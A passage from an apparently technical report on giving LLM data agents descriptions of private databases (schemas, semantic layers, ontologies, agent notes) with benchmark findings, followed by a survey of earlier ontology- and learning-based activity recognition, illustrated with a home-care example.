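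The size of the effect varied, and Qwen 2.5 72B lost only 6 points, from 56 to 50 percent. On a less familiar set of questions, no model got more than 15 percent right even with the real codes. The team attributes this to the lack of memorised material, but those questions also combine more conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The renaming test isolates it because only the codes and the mention of Wikidata changed.

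Fine-tuning on examples doesn't remove the problem. Singh and colleagues describe a model that another team fine-tuned. It scored 61 on DBpedia, whose identifiers are mostly readable names, but 13 on Wikidata, where it made up identifier codes.

A model cannot rely on memory to query a private graph, so the prompt has to describe the schema. In Smeros and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the company graph rose as they put more of the schema in the prompt. The amount hardly mattered for DBpedia, because the models partly knew its schema already. With a full description and worked examples, a private graph need not be harder than a public one, and SPARQL-LLM scored higher on the company graph than on DBpedia in 2026. It helped that the company graph was small, with 13 classes and 30 properties in the 2025 version. The home-care graph is smaller still, but no model has seen its identifiers before.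 A test on Wikidata would therefore overstate how well an agent could query the home-care graph from memory, and the service would learn more by testing the agent on fifty questions about its own records.

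## Describing the data to the agent

An agent that queries a private database can learn what the data mean by reading a description, examining the data, or both. The description may be a list of columns, a set of business definitions or a full ontology, and some agents also write notes for themselves. A longer description isn't always better, and in several tests from 2026, describing the data made strong models less accurate.

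### Five ways to describe "on an anti-inflammatory"

The raw schema is what the database can report about itself:

```sql
CREATE TABLE drug (
  name text PRIMARY KEY, class text, broader_class text);
CREATE TABLE medication (
  client text, drug text REFERENCES drug (name),
  start_date date, end_date date,
  PRIMARY KEY (client, drug, start_date));
```

This is enough to join the two tables, but it doesn't include the word "anti-inflammatory" or the meaning of a blank end date.

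Column notes add a sentence or two about each column, and PostgreSQL can store them next to the data:

```sql
COMMENT ON COLUMN medication.end_date IS
  'Day the client stopped the drug. Blank means still taking it.';
COMMENT ON COLUMN drug.broader_class IS
  'Group above class, such as anti-inflammatory. Blank if none.';
```

These two notes would prevent most of the wrong queries for the manager's question. They still leave open whether a client who uses ibuprofen gel counts.

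A semantic layer defines the whole phrase. Suppose the service decides that gels do count. In an invented format, the entry might be:

```yaml
metric:  clients_on_drug_class
count:   distinct medication.client
join:    medication.drug = drug.name
class:   drug.class or drug.broader_class
current: start_date <= date and (end_date is null or end_date > date)
note:    gels and creams count
owner:   head of nursing
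```

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* distinguishes two forms of semantic layer. In one, the model only chooses a metric and its filters, and software turns that choice into SQL. In the other, the definitions are text in the prompt, and the model must apply them correctly. Both forms typically specify which table to trust for which question, how to calculate each metric, which joins to use and what an ambiguous word means by default.

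An ontology describes drugs in general:

```turtle
:NSAID          rdfs:subClassOf :AntiInflammatory .
:Corticosteroid rdfs:subClassOf :AntiInflammatory .
```

The first line is already in the home-care graph. The second lets a reasoner conclude that the steroid prednisolone is an anti-inflammatory too, if the graph records it as a corticosteroid. An ontology helps less with the word "on", because under OWL's open-world assumption a missing end date doesn't show that a course is current. The service would have to record which courses are current or leave that test to the query.

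Finally, an agent can save notes after a session, for example:

- "Anti-inflammatory" is a value of `broader_class`, not `class`.
- Filtering on `end_date` makes no difference to the count.

The first note saves the next agent a failed query. The second is true on 6 December, when the query returns 2 with or without the filter. But if Ada stops ibuprofen the next day, the right answer becomes 1, and an agent that trusts the note will still report 2.

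### The 2023 insurance benchmark

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) compared SQL with a knowledge graph over the same data in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, an early and much-cited test of descriptions. They wrote 43 questions about 13 tables from a standard database design for insurers. For SQL, they gave GPT-4 each question with the table definitions. For SPARQL, they gave it the question with an ontology of insurance terms, and a virtual graph translated its query into SQL. GPT-4 got no worked examples and no chance to correct itself. Over repeated runs, it averaged 16.7 percent accuracy with SQL and 54.2 percent with SPARQL.

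| Type of question | SQL | SPARQL |
|---|---|---|
| Simple report, up to 4 tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculated metric, up to 4 tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple report, more than 4 tables | 0% | 36% |
| Calculated metric, more than 4 tables | 0% | 39% |

GPT-4 also made different kinds of errors in SQL and SPARQL. Its wrong SQL contained made-up columns, values and joins. Its wrong SPARQL followed an incorrect path through the ontology or reversed the direction of a property, but Sequeda and colleagues found no made-up classes or properties in it.

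The comparison was uneven because the SPARQL prompt included a description of the business, while the SQL prompt had only table definitions. The gap therefore reflects the value of both the description and the graph. Sequeda and colleagues expect critics to call the result predictable, and answer that nobody had yet measured the size of the gap. The tables also held only a couple of rows each, so a faulty query could return the right answer by luck.

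All three authors worked at data.world, which sells a data catalogue built on a knowledge graph. They ran the test on its platform and concluded that companies should invest in knowledge graphs. data.world (2023) then promoted the finding, identifying Jacob as its chief technology officer. But the team published the data, questions and reference queries, so others could rerun the test.

Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, reran 11 of the questions with newer models, 20 times each. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, and they tested that product instead of a knowledge graph:

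| Method | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL on the original tables | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer on the original tables | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| SQL with three added tables | | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer with three added tables | | 98.2% | 100% |

On the original tables, the newer models answered eight of the 11 questions correctly every time through the semantic layer and never answered the other three. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* explains that those three need joins that its layer can't express. A language model then designed three more tables, combining some of the existing ones, to let the layer cover every question. The scores in the last two rows therefore show what is possible after tailoring the data to known questions. The new tables improved SQL's scores almost as much as the semantic layer's.

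When a question was outside the semantic layer's scope, the model got an error message, whereas with SQL it tended to return a plausible wrong number. This is an advantage of the semantic layer, but it can still give a wrong answer without an error message if the model picks the wrong metric or someone has defined the metric wrongly.

*How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that a system from another company, Bodo, has since given 220 correct answers out of 220 without hand-written definitions. The system builds its description by profiling the database automatically. The benchmark's 11 public questions can no longer distinguish between good systems.

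Better models and better-designed tables have closed most of the original gap without a graph, but the graph itself may still help. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) reports a test in which Fitch and Kurtz derived a graph and a relational database from one ontology and used the same models on both. SPARQL scored 100 percent and SQL 57 percent. This comparison is fairer than the one from 2023, although tables derived from an ontology may differ from those a business has built up over years.

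### General agents and the errors they still make

*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a data agent will still matter as models improve. It compares Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, with purpose-built data agents on two benchmarks. TAG-Bench questions combine a database query with judgment or general knowledge, and DAB spreads business data over several databases. The models were o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026).

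With o3, a purpose-built SQL pipeline beat the coding agent on TAG-Bench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the coding agent was clearly ahead on both benchmarks, and on TAG-Bench it was about as accurate as queries written by experts. On DAB, switching from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the coding agent's score by more than 35 points and cut its steps to about a quarter. The SQL pipeline's full code isn't public, so Patel and colleagues rebuilt it from its published prompt. They left out the parts that generate and select among several drafts, so the original might have done better.

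They then had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the coding agent's failures by cause. Execution errors had become rare. More than 60 percent of the newest model's failures came from misunderstanding the data or the task. In some, the agent misread the question or used a poor substitute for what was requested. In others, it chose the wrong table, field or metric, or matched the wrong names and identifiers.

The agent seemed to lack knowledge of the particular data, so Patel and colleagues tried supplying it as notes. GPT-5.6 Sol prepared sets of notes in advance from 12 sample questions, each set with a different aim. The researchers then added each set to the prompt for 42 other DAB questions. The last method here, GEPA, is an existing technique that improves a prompt by trial and reflection.

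| Aim of the notes | Time to build | Cost to build | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 min 45 s | $1.09 | 2.5 KB |
| Speed | 2 min 35 s | $1.13 | 2.3 KB |
| Knowledge of the schema | 57 min | $9.60 | 162 KB |
| Accuracy, using GEPA | 23 min | $12.16 | 7.6 KB |

The first set raised accuracy by 19 points, or about eight of the 42 questions. It contained rules for checking and hardly anything about the data, because the researchers had told the model to leave out dataset names and details of the examples. One rule was to remove duplicates when the same thing can have several rows, as `DISTINCT` does in the manager's query. Another was the local closed-world assumption, which treats a missing row as "absent" only if the source covers everyone who could be in it.

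The agent searched all the databases at length to write the schema notes. When it later used the notes, it spent far fewer steps exploring, but its accuracy fell modestly. Patel and colleagues suggest that it relied too heavily on the notes, which may also have fitted the 12 samples too closely. None of the notes made the agent faster overall, and even those written for speed left it slower than an agent without notes.

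### Descriptions that stop an agent from looking

*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar problem with semantic layers. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks, with answers in files, databases, documents and web pages. GPT-5.5 wrote the semantic layers from the data, listing what each source contains, how to read its values and how it joins to other sources. A program put the most relevant entries in the agent's prompt, with an instruction to verify them.

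The models fell into three groups according to how they behaved without the layer. The figures average over versions of the agent with and without two other techniques: splitting the work among several agents and condensing the agent's history.

| Models | Behaviour without the layer | Change in accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Almost always inspect the data | −0.4 points | 1.86 times |
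| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without using any tool | +3.0 points | 1.35 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Inspect the data, but often repeat themselves or give up | +4.6 points | 1.14 times |

The last group ended about 15 percent of its runs by reporting no relevant data. In most of these cases the data existed, since at least one of the strongest models solved 80 percent of the same tasks. A layer that names the likely file helps these models keep searching, and on one benchmark it halved the number of times they gave up. All three groups made 22 to 30 percent fewer calls with the layer, but the cost still rose because every prompt included the layer's entries.

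The average obscures some serious failures by the strongest models. With the layer, Opus used no tools on 73 runs where it had used them without the layer, and used tools on only 11 runs where it hadn't before. Across all the runs where the strongest models stopped using tools, their accuracy fell from 68 to 31 percent.

The layer itself was seldom wrong. Sourati and colleagues examined 100 cases in which these models answered correctly without the layer but incorrectly with it. The layer had misled the agent in 2 cases, and the agent had stopped checking in 25. In one set of tasks about water quality at beaches, the layer correctly recorded that each row held one value for a type of bacteria. Opus and Sonnet read only that column when they had the layer. Without it, they had looked at the headers and found the columns for individual sites that they also needed.

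Whether a model uses a tool before answering can depend on its settings. By default, GPT-5.4 doesn't reason before answering. Turning reasoning on cut the share of answers it gave without a tool from 24 to 3 percent on one benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 35 points, far more than the semantic layer had added. GPT-5.5 still tended to answer without a tool even at high reasoning effort. Before adding a semantic layer, it is worth running the agent on a few dozen questions and counting how often it answers without using a tool or gives up.

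### Why some notes help a strong agent and others don't

The two studies tested different kinds of help, so their results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 19 points from its notes, and the notes that helped were rules for checking. The strongest models in the later study gained nothing from a semantic layer, which described the data. Schema notes, the closest equivalent in Patel and colleagues' test, also failed to help. In both studies, a strong agent that had a description explored less and sometimes skipped a check it needed. Rules for checking encourage the agent to explore and check more.

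Models also wrote both descriptions from the data, so a persistent agent could have found much of the same information by itself. Hand-written definitions can contain decisions that no query would reveal. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, three models answered 100 questions about retail data, with and without a 4-kilobyte document of definitions and conventions. They scored between 45.5 and 50.5 percent without the document and about 68 percent with it. Employees of Cube, which sells semantic layers, wrote the paper. The models had one attempt each and couldn't inspect the data. An agent that could inspect it would probably have found some of the conventions without help, so it might gain less from the document.

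The home-care service can apply the same distinction. An agent can discover with one query that "anti-inflammatory" is a value of `broader_class`, but it cannot learn by querying that gels count, because that is a decision the service made.

How the agent receives a description also affects its performance. *EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using a semantic layer built by a model. On a benchmark about company filings, pasting the layer into the prompt lowered the scores of five of the six models, with the largest drop, 15 points, for Claude Sonnet 5. In the other version, the agent used tools to search the layer and fetch only selected entries, and a second model refined the layer after studying the agent's successes and failures. This version raised all six scores, by 5 to 27 points.

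Search access seems to account for more of the gain than refinement does. For the four strongest models, the searchable layer added 12.3 points on average before refinement, and refinement added another 7.7. The builder worked from other questions in the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar kinds of questions.

These results favour giving a strong agent a short prompt that contains the organisation's decisions and a few rules for checking, and a tool for looking up longer descriptions. None of the studies tested exactly that combination. A weaker agent that tends to stop early may do better if its prompt names the likely tables.

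### Descriptions of data on the web

Publishers can also attach machine-readable descriptions to the datasets they put on the web, usually in a shared vocabulary called schema.org. These descriptions help an agent find data, a different task from querying a database it already has. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed et al., 2026) compared two agents on 58 short searches such as "air quality baltimore". Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could return up to three datasets per search. One searched the web through Google, and the other searched Google Dataset Search, an index of 90 million datasets whose pages carry such descriptions.

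| | Ordinary web search | Search of described datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Searches answered | 56 of 58 | 40 of 58 |
| Datasets returned | 164 | 112 |
| Highly relevant | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| Offered machine-readable data | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Met all three criteria | 28.0% | 46.4% |

The descriptions didn't make the results more relevant, but they made the agent more likely to reach a file it could process rather than an article about the data. The third criterion required the page to be a catalogue entry with detailed metadata, which favours an agent that searches only described pages. The agents found similar numbers of fully usable datasets, 52 against 46. The researchers, who work at Google and helped build Dataset Search, recommend searching the described datasets first, then the open web if that finds nothing, which would keep most of the coverage of ordinary search.

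### How descriptions go stale

A description can become wrong without any change to the schema. Suppose the home-care staff start entering planned end dates in advance, and a nurse records that Ben's naproxen will end on 20 December. According to the column note, a blank end date still means current use. On 6 December, an agent that follows the note looks for blank end dates, so it misses Ben and reports 1 client instead of 2. The metric in the semantic layer still gives 2, because it compares the end date with the date in question.

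Adding a column causes a different problem. *SynthCorp* (2026), a system that simulates company data to test agents, includes a café that adds `milk_choice` to its menu table and leaves the old rows blank. If the home-care service added a column `form` for tablets and gels, all five existing rows of `medication` would be blank too. A query for clients on anti-inflammatory tablets would return 0. The column's description has to include the date staff began to fill it in.

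Other knowledge never gets into the description. *SynthCorp* also simulates new, undocumented tables and rules that exist only in a memo, such as one that excludes staff-discounted sales from revenue. According to *Data Agents Need a Map* (2026), the people who write semantic layers can't keep pace with changes in the data. The paper describes Auto-Ontology, a system that drafts terms and their SQL definitions but still requires reviewers to certify them.

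Patel and colleagues suggest several ways to keep notes current. A system could recheck an entry whenever an agent uses it, update only the entries that a change affects, or regenerate all the notes from time to time. Regenerating their schema notes every night would cost about $3,500 a year for a dozen small datasets, at $9.60 a build. Nightly regeneration would keep facts about the tables current, but it couldn't recover a decision that nobody had written down.

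### Who keeps them up to date

OpenAI divides the work of describing data to its agent between people and software. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes six layers of context, including human annotations, information drawn from code and the agent's memory. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, the people responsible for a table write its description and known problems, while a nightly job reads the code that produces the tables. The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system* reports that the descriptions derived from this code update automatically when it changes. The agent's memory stores corrections from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's example, a question about daily users took 1 minute 22 seconds with memory, but the agent was still working after more than 22 minutes without it.

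Software can't decide what a business term should mean, so each definition needs a named owner. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026) describes how, when one team runs the source system and another runs the central store, neither is responsible for data quality from end to end. It recommends a named steward for each area and a formal process for changes.

At the home-care service, the head of nursing should be responsible for the definition of "on an anti-inflammatory", because the definition affects care. The database administrator can be responsible for the joins and column notes. Anyone who changes how staff enter end dates should have to tell both of them before the change takes effect.

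Edits to a description need testing. In Chong and colleagues' system, the model that refined the layer could keep an edit only if it raised the score on a separate set of questions. Removing that test lowered the final score by 11.2 points. The questions also need rerunning when the model changes, because each model tested scored at least 5.7 points lower with a layer refined for another model than with the layer refined for it.

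The agent's own notes are the easiest to add and the least likely to have an owner. Storing each note with its date and the query behind it helps, because someone can then rerun the query. Chong and colleagues kept such evidence for the entries in their layer, and the agent's score fell by 8.7 points when the evidence was hidden from it. At the home-care service, rerunning the query would show that the note saying the end-date filter makes no difference was wrong as soon as Ada stopped taking ibuprofen.

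## Rules and learned models in earlier context-aware systems

About twenty years before language-model agents, researchers in context-aware computing were connecting software to ontologies, rules and live data. They built phones, offices and homes that adapted to what people were doing. Sensors supply much of what Dey called context, but they measure movement, power use and location, while an application has to adapt to whether someone is cooking, asleep or in a meeting. Researchers disagreed about whether people should write the rules that connect sensor readings to situations or software should learn the connection from examples.

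### From a stove reading to "cooking"

Suppose the home-care service wants to know whether Ada still cooks for herself, because a change in her habits could be an early sign of illness. With her agreement, it puts a motion sensor in her kitchen and a power meter on her electric stove:

| Time | Movement in kitchen | Stove power | What Ada is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Yes | 0 W | Chopping vegetables |
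| 12:10 | Yes | 1,500 W | Frying them |
| 12:25 | No | 300 W | Sitting in the living room while soup simmers |
| 12:45 | Yes | 0 W | Serving the soup |

A simple rule turns the readings into a situation:

```
IF   the kitchen sensor detects movement
AND  the stove draws more than 100 watts
THEN Ada is cooking
```

The rule is right at 12:10 but misses the simmering soup at 12:25. Keeping the situation separate from the readings is still useful. If Ada buys a gas stove, someone has to change the rule, but every application that uses "cooking" can stay the same. *A Survey of Context Modelling and Reasoning Techniques* (Bettini, Brdiczka and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a meeting, which software could detect from people's diaries, weight sensors in the floor or full coffee cups in a room. An application that silences phones needs only the conclusion that a meeting is in progress.

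### How SOCAM, CONON and CoBrA worked

SOCAM was middleware, software that sits between the sensors and the applications. *An Ontology-based Context Model in Intelligent Environments* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2004) describes how it represented a home. SOCAM's ontology, called CONON, had two levels. The top level contained classes for people, locations, computing devices and activities. The lower level consisted of more detailed ontologies for particular settings, such as a home or a car, and the system could swap them when a user left the house to drive.

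SOCAM converted each sensor reading into OWL so that a reasoner could combine it with the class definitions. Users could also write rules. In one example from Gu and colleagues, John is asleep if he is lying down in the main bedroom, the door is closed and the curtain is not open. His phone can then send calls to voicemail.

The system also recorded whether each fact came from a sensor, a user, a combination of other facts or a rule. Sensor readings carried up to four measures of quality: accuracy, resolution (the smallest difference the sensor can detect), certainty and freshness. These measures help when sensors disagree. If a location sensor with 60 percent accuracy reports a child outside the bedroom and one with 80 percent accuracy reports him inside, the system can use the second reading. Gu and colleagues were still building their prototype, so their paper doesn't measure how often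 SOCAM recognised a situation correctly.

CoBrA, the Context Broker Architecture, used a central program called a broker to support applications in places such as meeting rooms. Bettini and colleagues show how a system can use OWL to recognise a meeting in such a place. Their ontology describes a business meeting as an activity in a conference room of a company building, with at least two participants, all of them employees. When sensors find Alina, Will and Mary at the same table, the system creates an activity with the three as participants. The reasoner then identifies "business meeting" as the most specific class that fits the activity. It can reach this conclusion only if the data also record that the three are different people and that nobody else is taking part, since OWL assumes neither.

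### Why designers chose ontologies

Early systems stored context as pairs of names and values, such as "location = kitchen". Strang and Linnhoff-Popien (2004), in *A Context Modeling Survey*, found such pairs easy to manage but weak in most other respects. For example, they have no schema to check values against. They called ontologies a promising instrument, partly because ontologies give separate systems a shared vocabulary. A request to print on "the printer near me" works only if the phone and the printer service use the same definition of "near".

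Ontologies also let a reasoner check for contradictions. It can reject a class that falls under two classes with no members in common. If the ontology rules out a person being in two rooms at once, the reasoner can also detect when someone appears to be. In Ada's home, such a contradiction might reveal a faulty motion sensor.

Another advantage is that people can follow the reasoning. If the service asks why the system recorded "cooking" at 12:10, the answer is the movement, the 1,500 watts and the rule. *Human Activity Recognition Models* (2021), which presents an ontology-based system, notes that carers' assessments of daily activities vary with the person and the carer's experience. It recommends developing recognition systems with carers and specialists in old age so that the results can be explained.

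These arguments were mostly based on design requirements. *Analyzing the Modeling of Context with Ontologies* (Krummenacher, Lausen and colleagues, 2007) described ontologies as widely accepted for modelling context, but still listed identifying their benefits and difficulties as an important next step.

### Noise, time and exceptions

Sensor readings can be wrong or out of date. A GPS position can be several metres off, and a sensor that counts the people in a room may miss someone. Standard OWL treats a statement as true, false or unknown, so it can't record that Ada is probably in the kitchen. Bettini and colleagues found that ontology languages and their tools didn't properly support uncertainty. A database-style alternative, the Context Modelling Language, could at least store conflicting reports. If one sensor put Ada in the kitchen and another put her in the dining room, a query asking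 whether she was in the kitchen would return "possibly true".

Time was another weakness. The service could fix the rule for 12:25 by accepting any movement in the last 20 minutes. But if Ada then went out and left the stove on, the service would report "cooking" for 20 minutes instead of raising an alarm. A better rule would use the order and duration of events, but OWL has no built-in way to reason about them. An OWL reasoner also can't create a new activity from a group of events, so Meditskos, Dasiopoulou and colleagues added SPARQL rules that combine simple activities into larger ones. As late as 2013, Okeyo, Chen and Wang observed in *An Agent-mediated Ontology-based Approach* that most ontology research had dealt only with simple activities.

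Exceptions multiply quickly. A nurse may cook for Ada and produce the same readings. Ada may make a salad without using the stove, or use it only to boil water for tea. Each case needs another condition, and people also perform the same steps in different orders. Riboni, Sztyler and colleagues considered it unfeasible to list every sequence of actions that makes up a complex activity (*Unsupervised Recognition of Interleaved Activities of Daily Living through Ontological and Probabilistic Reasoning*, 2016).

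The version of OWL in use at the time couldn't express some ordinary relations. For example, it couldn't define colleagues as two people with the same employer, because it had no way to chain two properties together. Adding unrestricted rules would have solved the problem but made the language undecidable, so no reasoner could guarantee an answer to every question. OWL 2 later added a restricted form of chaining.

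### Reasoning in advance to save time

To recognise Alina's meeting, the reasoner has to find the most specific class for the new activity. In the worst case, the time this takes grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem. Good reasoners avoid the worst case on many ontologies, but Bettini and colleagues cite experiments with several context-aware systems that confirmed that reasoning can be slow in practice, especially when the ontology holds data about many individuals.

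Designers responded by running the reasoner before anyone needed the answer. The CARE system started it whenever important new data arrived and saved the result for a faster rule engine. But when an application needed the result, it could be out of date or not ready.

In *COSAR* (2011), Riboni and Bettini took this further by reasoning about kinds of activity and place instead of individual events. Their ontology had 35 classes of activity and 30 of location. For each of the 1,050 pairs, a server added a test statement, such as "someone is brushing their teeth in a living room", and checked whether it contradicted the ontology. The reasoner ruled out this pair because the ontology stated that brushing teeth requires a sink and that living rooms have no water fixtures. Someone had to state the lack of fixtures explicitly because, under the open-world reading, an unmentioned sink might still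 exist.

The phone then needed only the finished table and a learned classifier. Classifying one second of movement took less than 20 milliseconds with 15 measurements and less than 50 milliseconds with 150, and the time grew in proportion to the number of measurements. These times don't include the OWL reasoning, which the server had already done.

### Learning from labelled sensor data

The alternative to writing rules is to collect sensor data, have someone label what the person was doing, and train a classifier on the result. Suppose an observer labels several weeks in Ada's home. Ada is cooking in 5 percent of the minutes. The stove is on in 70 percent of her cooking minutes and in 1 percent of the others. When the stove is on, the probability that she is cooking is:

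(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.79

Unlike the rule, the classifier gives a probability, which it can combine with evidence from other sensors. A hidden Markov model, a common choice, also accounts for the order of activities. It treats the activity as a hidden state and learns from the labels how often one activity follows another and how often each activity triggers each sensor.

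Bettini and colleagues cite three learned systems that recognised situations such as presentations and discussions with 89 to 100 percent accuracy. The 100 percent result came from recordings that people had already divided into segments. Bettini and colleagues also warn that labelling data often takes as much human work as writing the definitions by hand. Some situations are also rare, such as a conference held once a year, and a system needs a recording of at least one to learn to recognise it.

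Labelling in a home also requires someone to watch the resident, in person or by camera, and the results may not transfer to another home. If Ben cooks with a microwave, his stove is usually off at mealtimes, so Ada's classifier would put the chance that he is cooking at under 2 percent. Riboni, Sztyler and colleagues concluded that each person would ideally need a large dataset of their own.

### Comparing and combining the two

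For years, researchers had measured the speed of ontology-based activity recognition but not its accuracy. *Is ontology-based activity recognition really effective?* (Riboni, Pareschi and colleagues, 2011) tested its accuracy on data from a smart home. The existing ontology methods did worse than learned ones, mainly because they couldn't reason about time. With simple temporal reasoning added, the ontology method did about as well as a hidden Markov model. These results, which the team called preliminary, suggest that the lack of temporal reasoning had hurt accuracy more than the use of hand-written knowledge.

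COSAR combined the two approaches. Six volunteers provided five hours of data by performing ten activities while carrying a GPS receiver, with motion sensors in a pocket and on a wrist. Riboni and Bettini trained the classifier on some of the volunteers and tested it on others.

In one example, Alice is strolling through a wood. The classifier gives walking downstairs a score of 0.45, strolling 0.39 and hiking downhill 0.16. The precomputed table excludes walking downstairs in a wood, so the system correctly chooses strolling. COSAR can also smooth its predictions over time. If it predicts jogging, jogging and then brushing teeth in three successive seconds, a majority vote changes the last prediction to jogging.

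| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned classifier | 80.2% |
| Classifier with smoothing | 84.7% |
| Classifier with ontology | 89.2% |
| Classifier with ontology and smoothing | 93.4% |

The classifier on its own also received the location as an input, so the ontology's gain didn't come from extra sensor data. The classifier would have needed many examples from woods to learn what people do there, whereas the ontology already contained that knowledge. The ontology didn't help with activities that can happen in the same place. Even the full system mistook 13 percent of the time spent writing on a blackboard for standing still. The gain from smoothing is probably overstated, because the test assumed each person kept up one activity for seven and a half minutes.

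### Rules with weights

Riboni, Sztyler and colleagues' 2016 system used an ontology and probabilities but needed no labelled data. Their example is a home with sensors on the stove, the cutlery drawer and the freezer. The ontology records what each sensor detects and what each object is for. A reasoner follows these links and infers, for instance, that a stove event can indicate a hot meal or tea. The program then divides the probability evenly among the possible activities:

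| Sensor event | Hot meal | Cold meal | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cutlery drawer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Freezer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reasoner also infers firm requirements. For example, a hot meal needs a cooking instrument, and the stove is the only one in this home, so every hot meal must include a stove event.

The system puts all this into a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules with weights. Breaking a weighted rule makes an account of the day less probable instead of impossible. The probability of an account *x* is:

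P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule *i*, nᵢ(x) is the number of times the rule holds in the account, and Z makes the probabilities of all accounts add up to 1.

Suppose Ada opens the freezer and the drawer and then turns on the stove, all within a few minutes. If she is making one hot meal, the weights from the table add up to 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1.33. If she is making a cold meal and a separate cup of tea, they also add up to 1.33. Another weighted rule breaks the tie because it favors assigning events close together in time to the same activity, so the single hot meal is more probable.

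The team tested the system on CASAS, a public dataset in which 21 people each performed eight activities in a smart-home laboratory, often switching between them. These are F1 scores out of 100, compared with those of a hidden Markov model from an earlier study:

| Activity | Hidden Markov model | Ontology with Markov logic |
|---|---|---|
| Watering plants | 28.5 | 72.0 |
| Making soup | 82.6 | 88.2 |
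| Cleaning | 88.1 | 57.4 |
| Mean of all eight | 70.0 | 78.1 |

The new system used only 25 of the 70 sensors. It did badly on cleaning, where the ontology only partly captured how people move around. More than half of its overall lead came from watering plants, for which the team had written a specific rule that someone gets water and goes to the plants shortly afterwards. Without that activity, its mean would be 79.0 and the other system's 75.9. When the team learned the probabilities from the data instead of inferring them from the ontology, the new system's mean rose only to 81.0, so the ontology was a fairly good substitute for labels.

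The other test was closer to home care. Eleven sensors recorded an elderly woman with mild cognitive impairment, who lived alone, for 55 days. The system scored 75.2 on cooking, close to the 75.7 of a method trained on labelled data. On taking medicines it scored 83.1, against 94.6 for the trained method, because no sensor was strongly linked to that activity. The system couldn't recognise eating, and the team left it out of the scores. The only relevant sensor detected when she was near the table, and she was often there for other reasons.

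The system's estimates were off by nine minutes on average for when cooking began and by 21 minutes for how long it lasted. That would be accurate enough for the service to check whether Ada had cooked, but not to time a reminder. A later version, *POLARIS* (2019), could recognise activities as they happened with essentially the same accuracy.

The same ontology worked in both homes, which is an advantage over a classifier that needs new labels for each home. But it was large, with 235 classes and 59 properties. A skilled researcher took one day to produce it by extending an existing ontology, and writing one from scratch would take much longer. The team also doubted that one ontology could cover every home and every person's habits. Riboni worked on all of these experiments, and the datasets were small, so the results are better evidence that combining the methods can work than of how much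 it would help elsewhere.

### Where the field stood before language models

Bettini and colleagues had already concluded that no single method met all the requirements, and recommended three layers. Statistical methods in the bottom layer would process the raw sensor data. A database and fast, simple rules in the middle layer would serve the applications. An ontology in the top layer would define the terms, check consistency and classify complex situations, mostly in advance.

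Bettini and colleagues had some evidence for limiting the ontology's role. A team led by Karen Henricksen had combined OWL with the Context Modelling Language and found that OWL was no better at deriving new facts than the simpler language. The team kept OWL for checking consistency and matching terms between systems. Bettini and colleagues left open how to combine the open-world reading of an ontology with the closed-world reading of a database, and how to combine probabilities with a logic that doesn't support them.

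Later work looked for sources of knowledge that took less effort to use. Salguero and Espinilla, in *Ontology-based feature generation to improve accuracy of activity recognition in smart environments*, used an ontology to generate inputs for a learned classifier. Civitarese, Bettini and colleagues had the system prompt residents to say what they were doing, which improved recognition with only a few questions. Riboni (2019), in *Sensor-based activity recognition*, describes building activity models from tagged images, which avoids both labelled sensor data and hand-written models. Researchers have since tried language models as another source of knowledge about everyday activities.

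There was still little evidence from ordinary homes. *Human Activity Recognition Models* reported in 2021 that little medical evidence showed how ready smart-home systems were to support elderly people, and suggested that engineers had not worked closely enough with carers and clinicians.

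## Dividing the reasoning between the language model and the rules

The designers of context-aware systems wrote rules by hand and trained classifiers for whatever the rules couldn't express. A language model can now do part of either job, so an agent's builder must decide which conclusions to leave to the model and which to fixed rules. Rules can run before the model sends any queries, answer a question that the model has translated into logic, or check an action that the model proposes. The model can also supply everyday knowledge that nobody has written down.

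### Ada's bleeding-risk alert

Suppose the home-care service has a safety rule. A client who currently takes an anticoagulant and an NSAID gets a bleeding-risk alert, because both kinds of drug make bleeding more likely. To apply it to the home-care graph, a rule engine also needs two supporting rules:

```
Rule 1  IF   a course has no end date
        THEN the course is current
Rule 2  IF   a current course has client C and drug D
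        AND  D belongs to class K
        THEN C takes a K
Rule 3  IF   C takes an anticoagulant
        AND  C takes an NSAID
        THEN C gets a bleeding-risk alert
```

The letters stand for any client, drug or class. The engine adds every fact that follows from the rules and repeats this until nothing new appears:

| Step | Rule | Facts it uses | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | `:course1` has no end date | `:course1` is current |
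| 2 | 1 | `:course2` has no end date | `:course2` is current |
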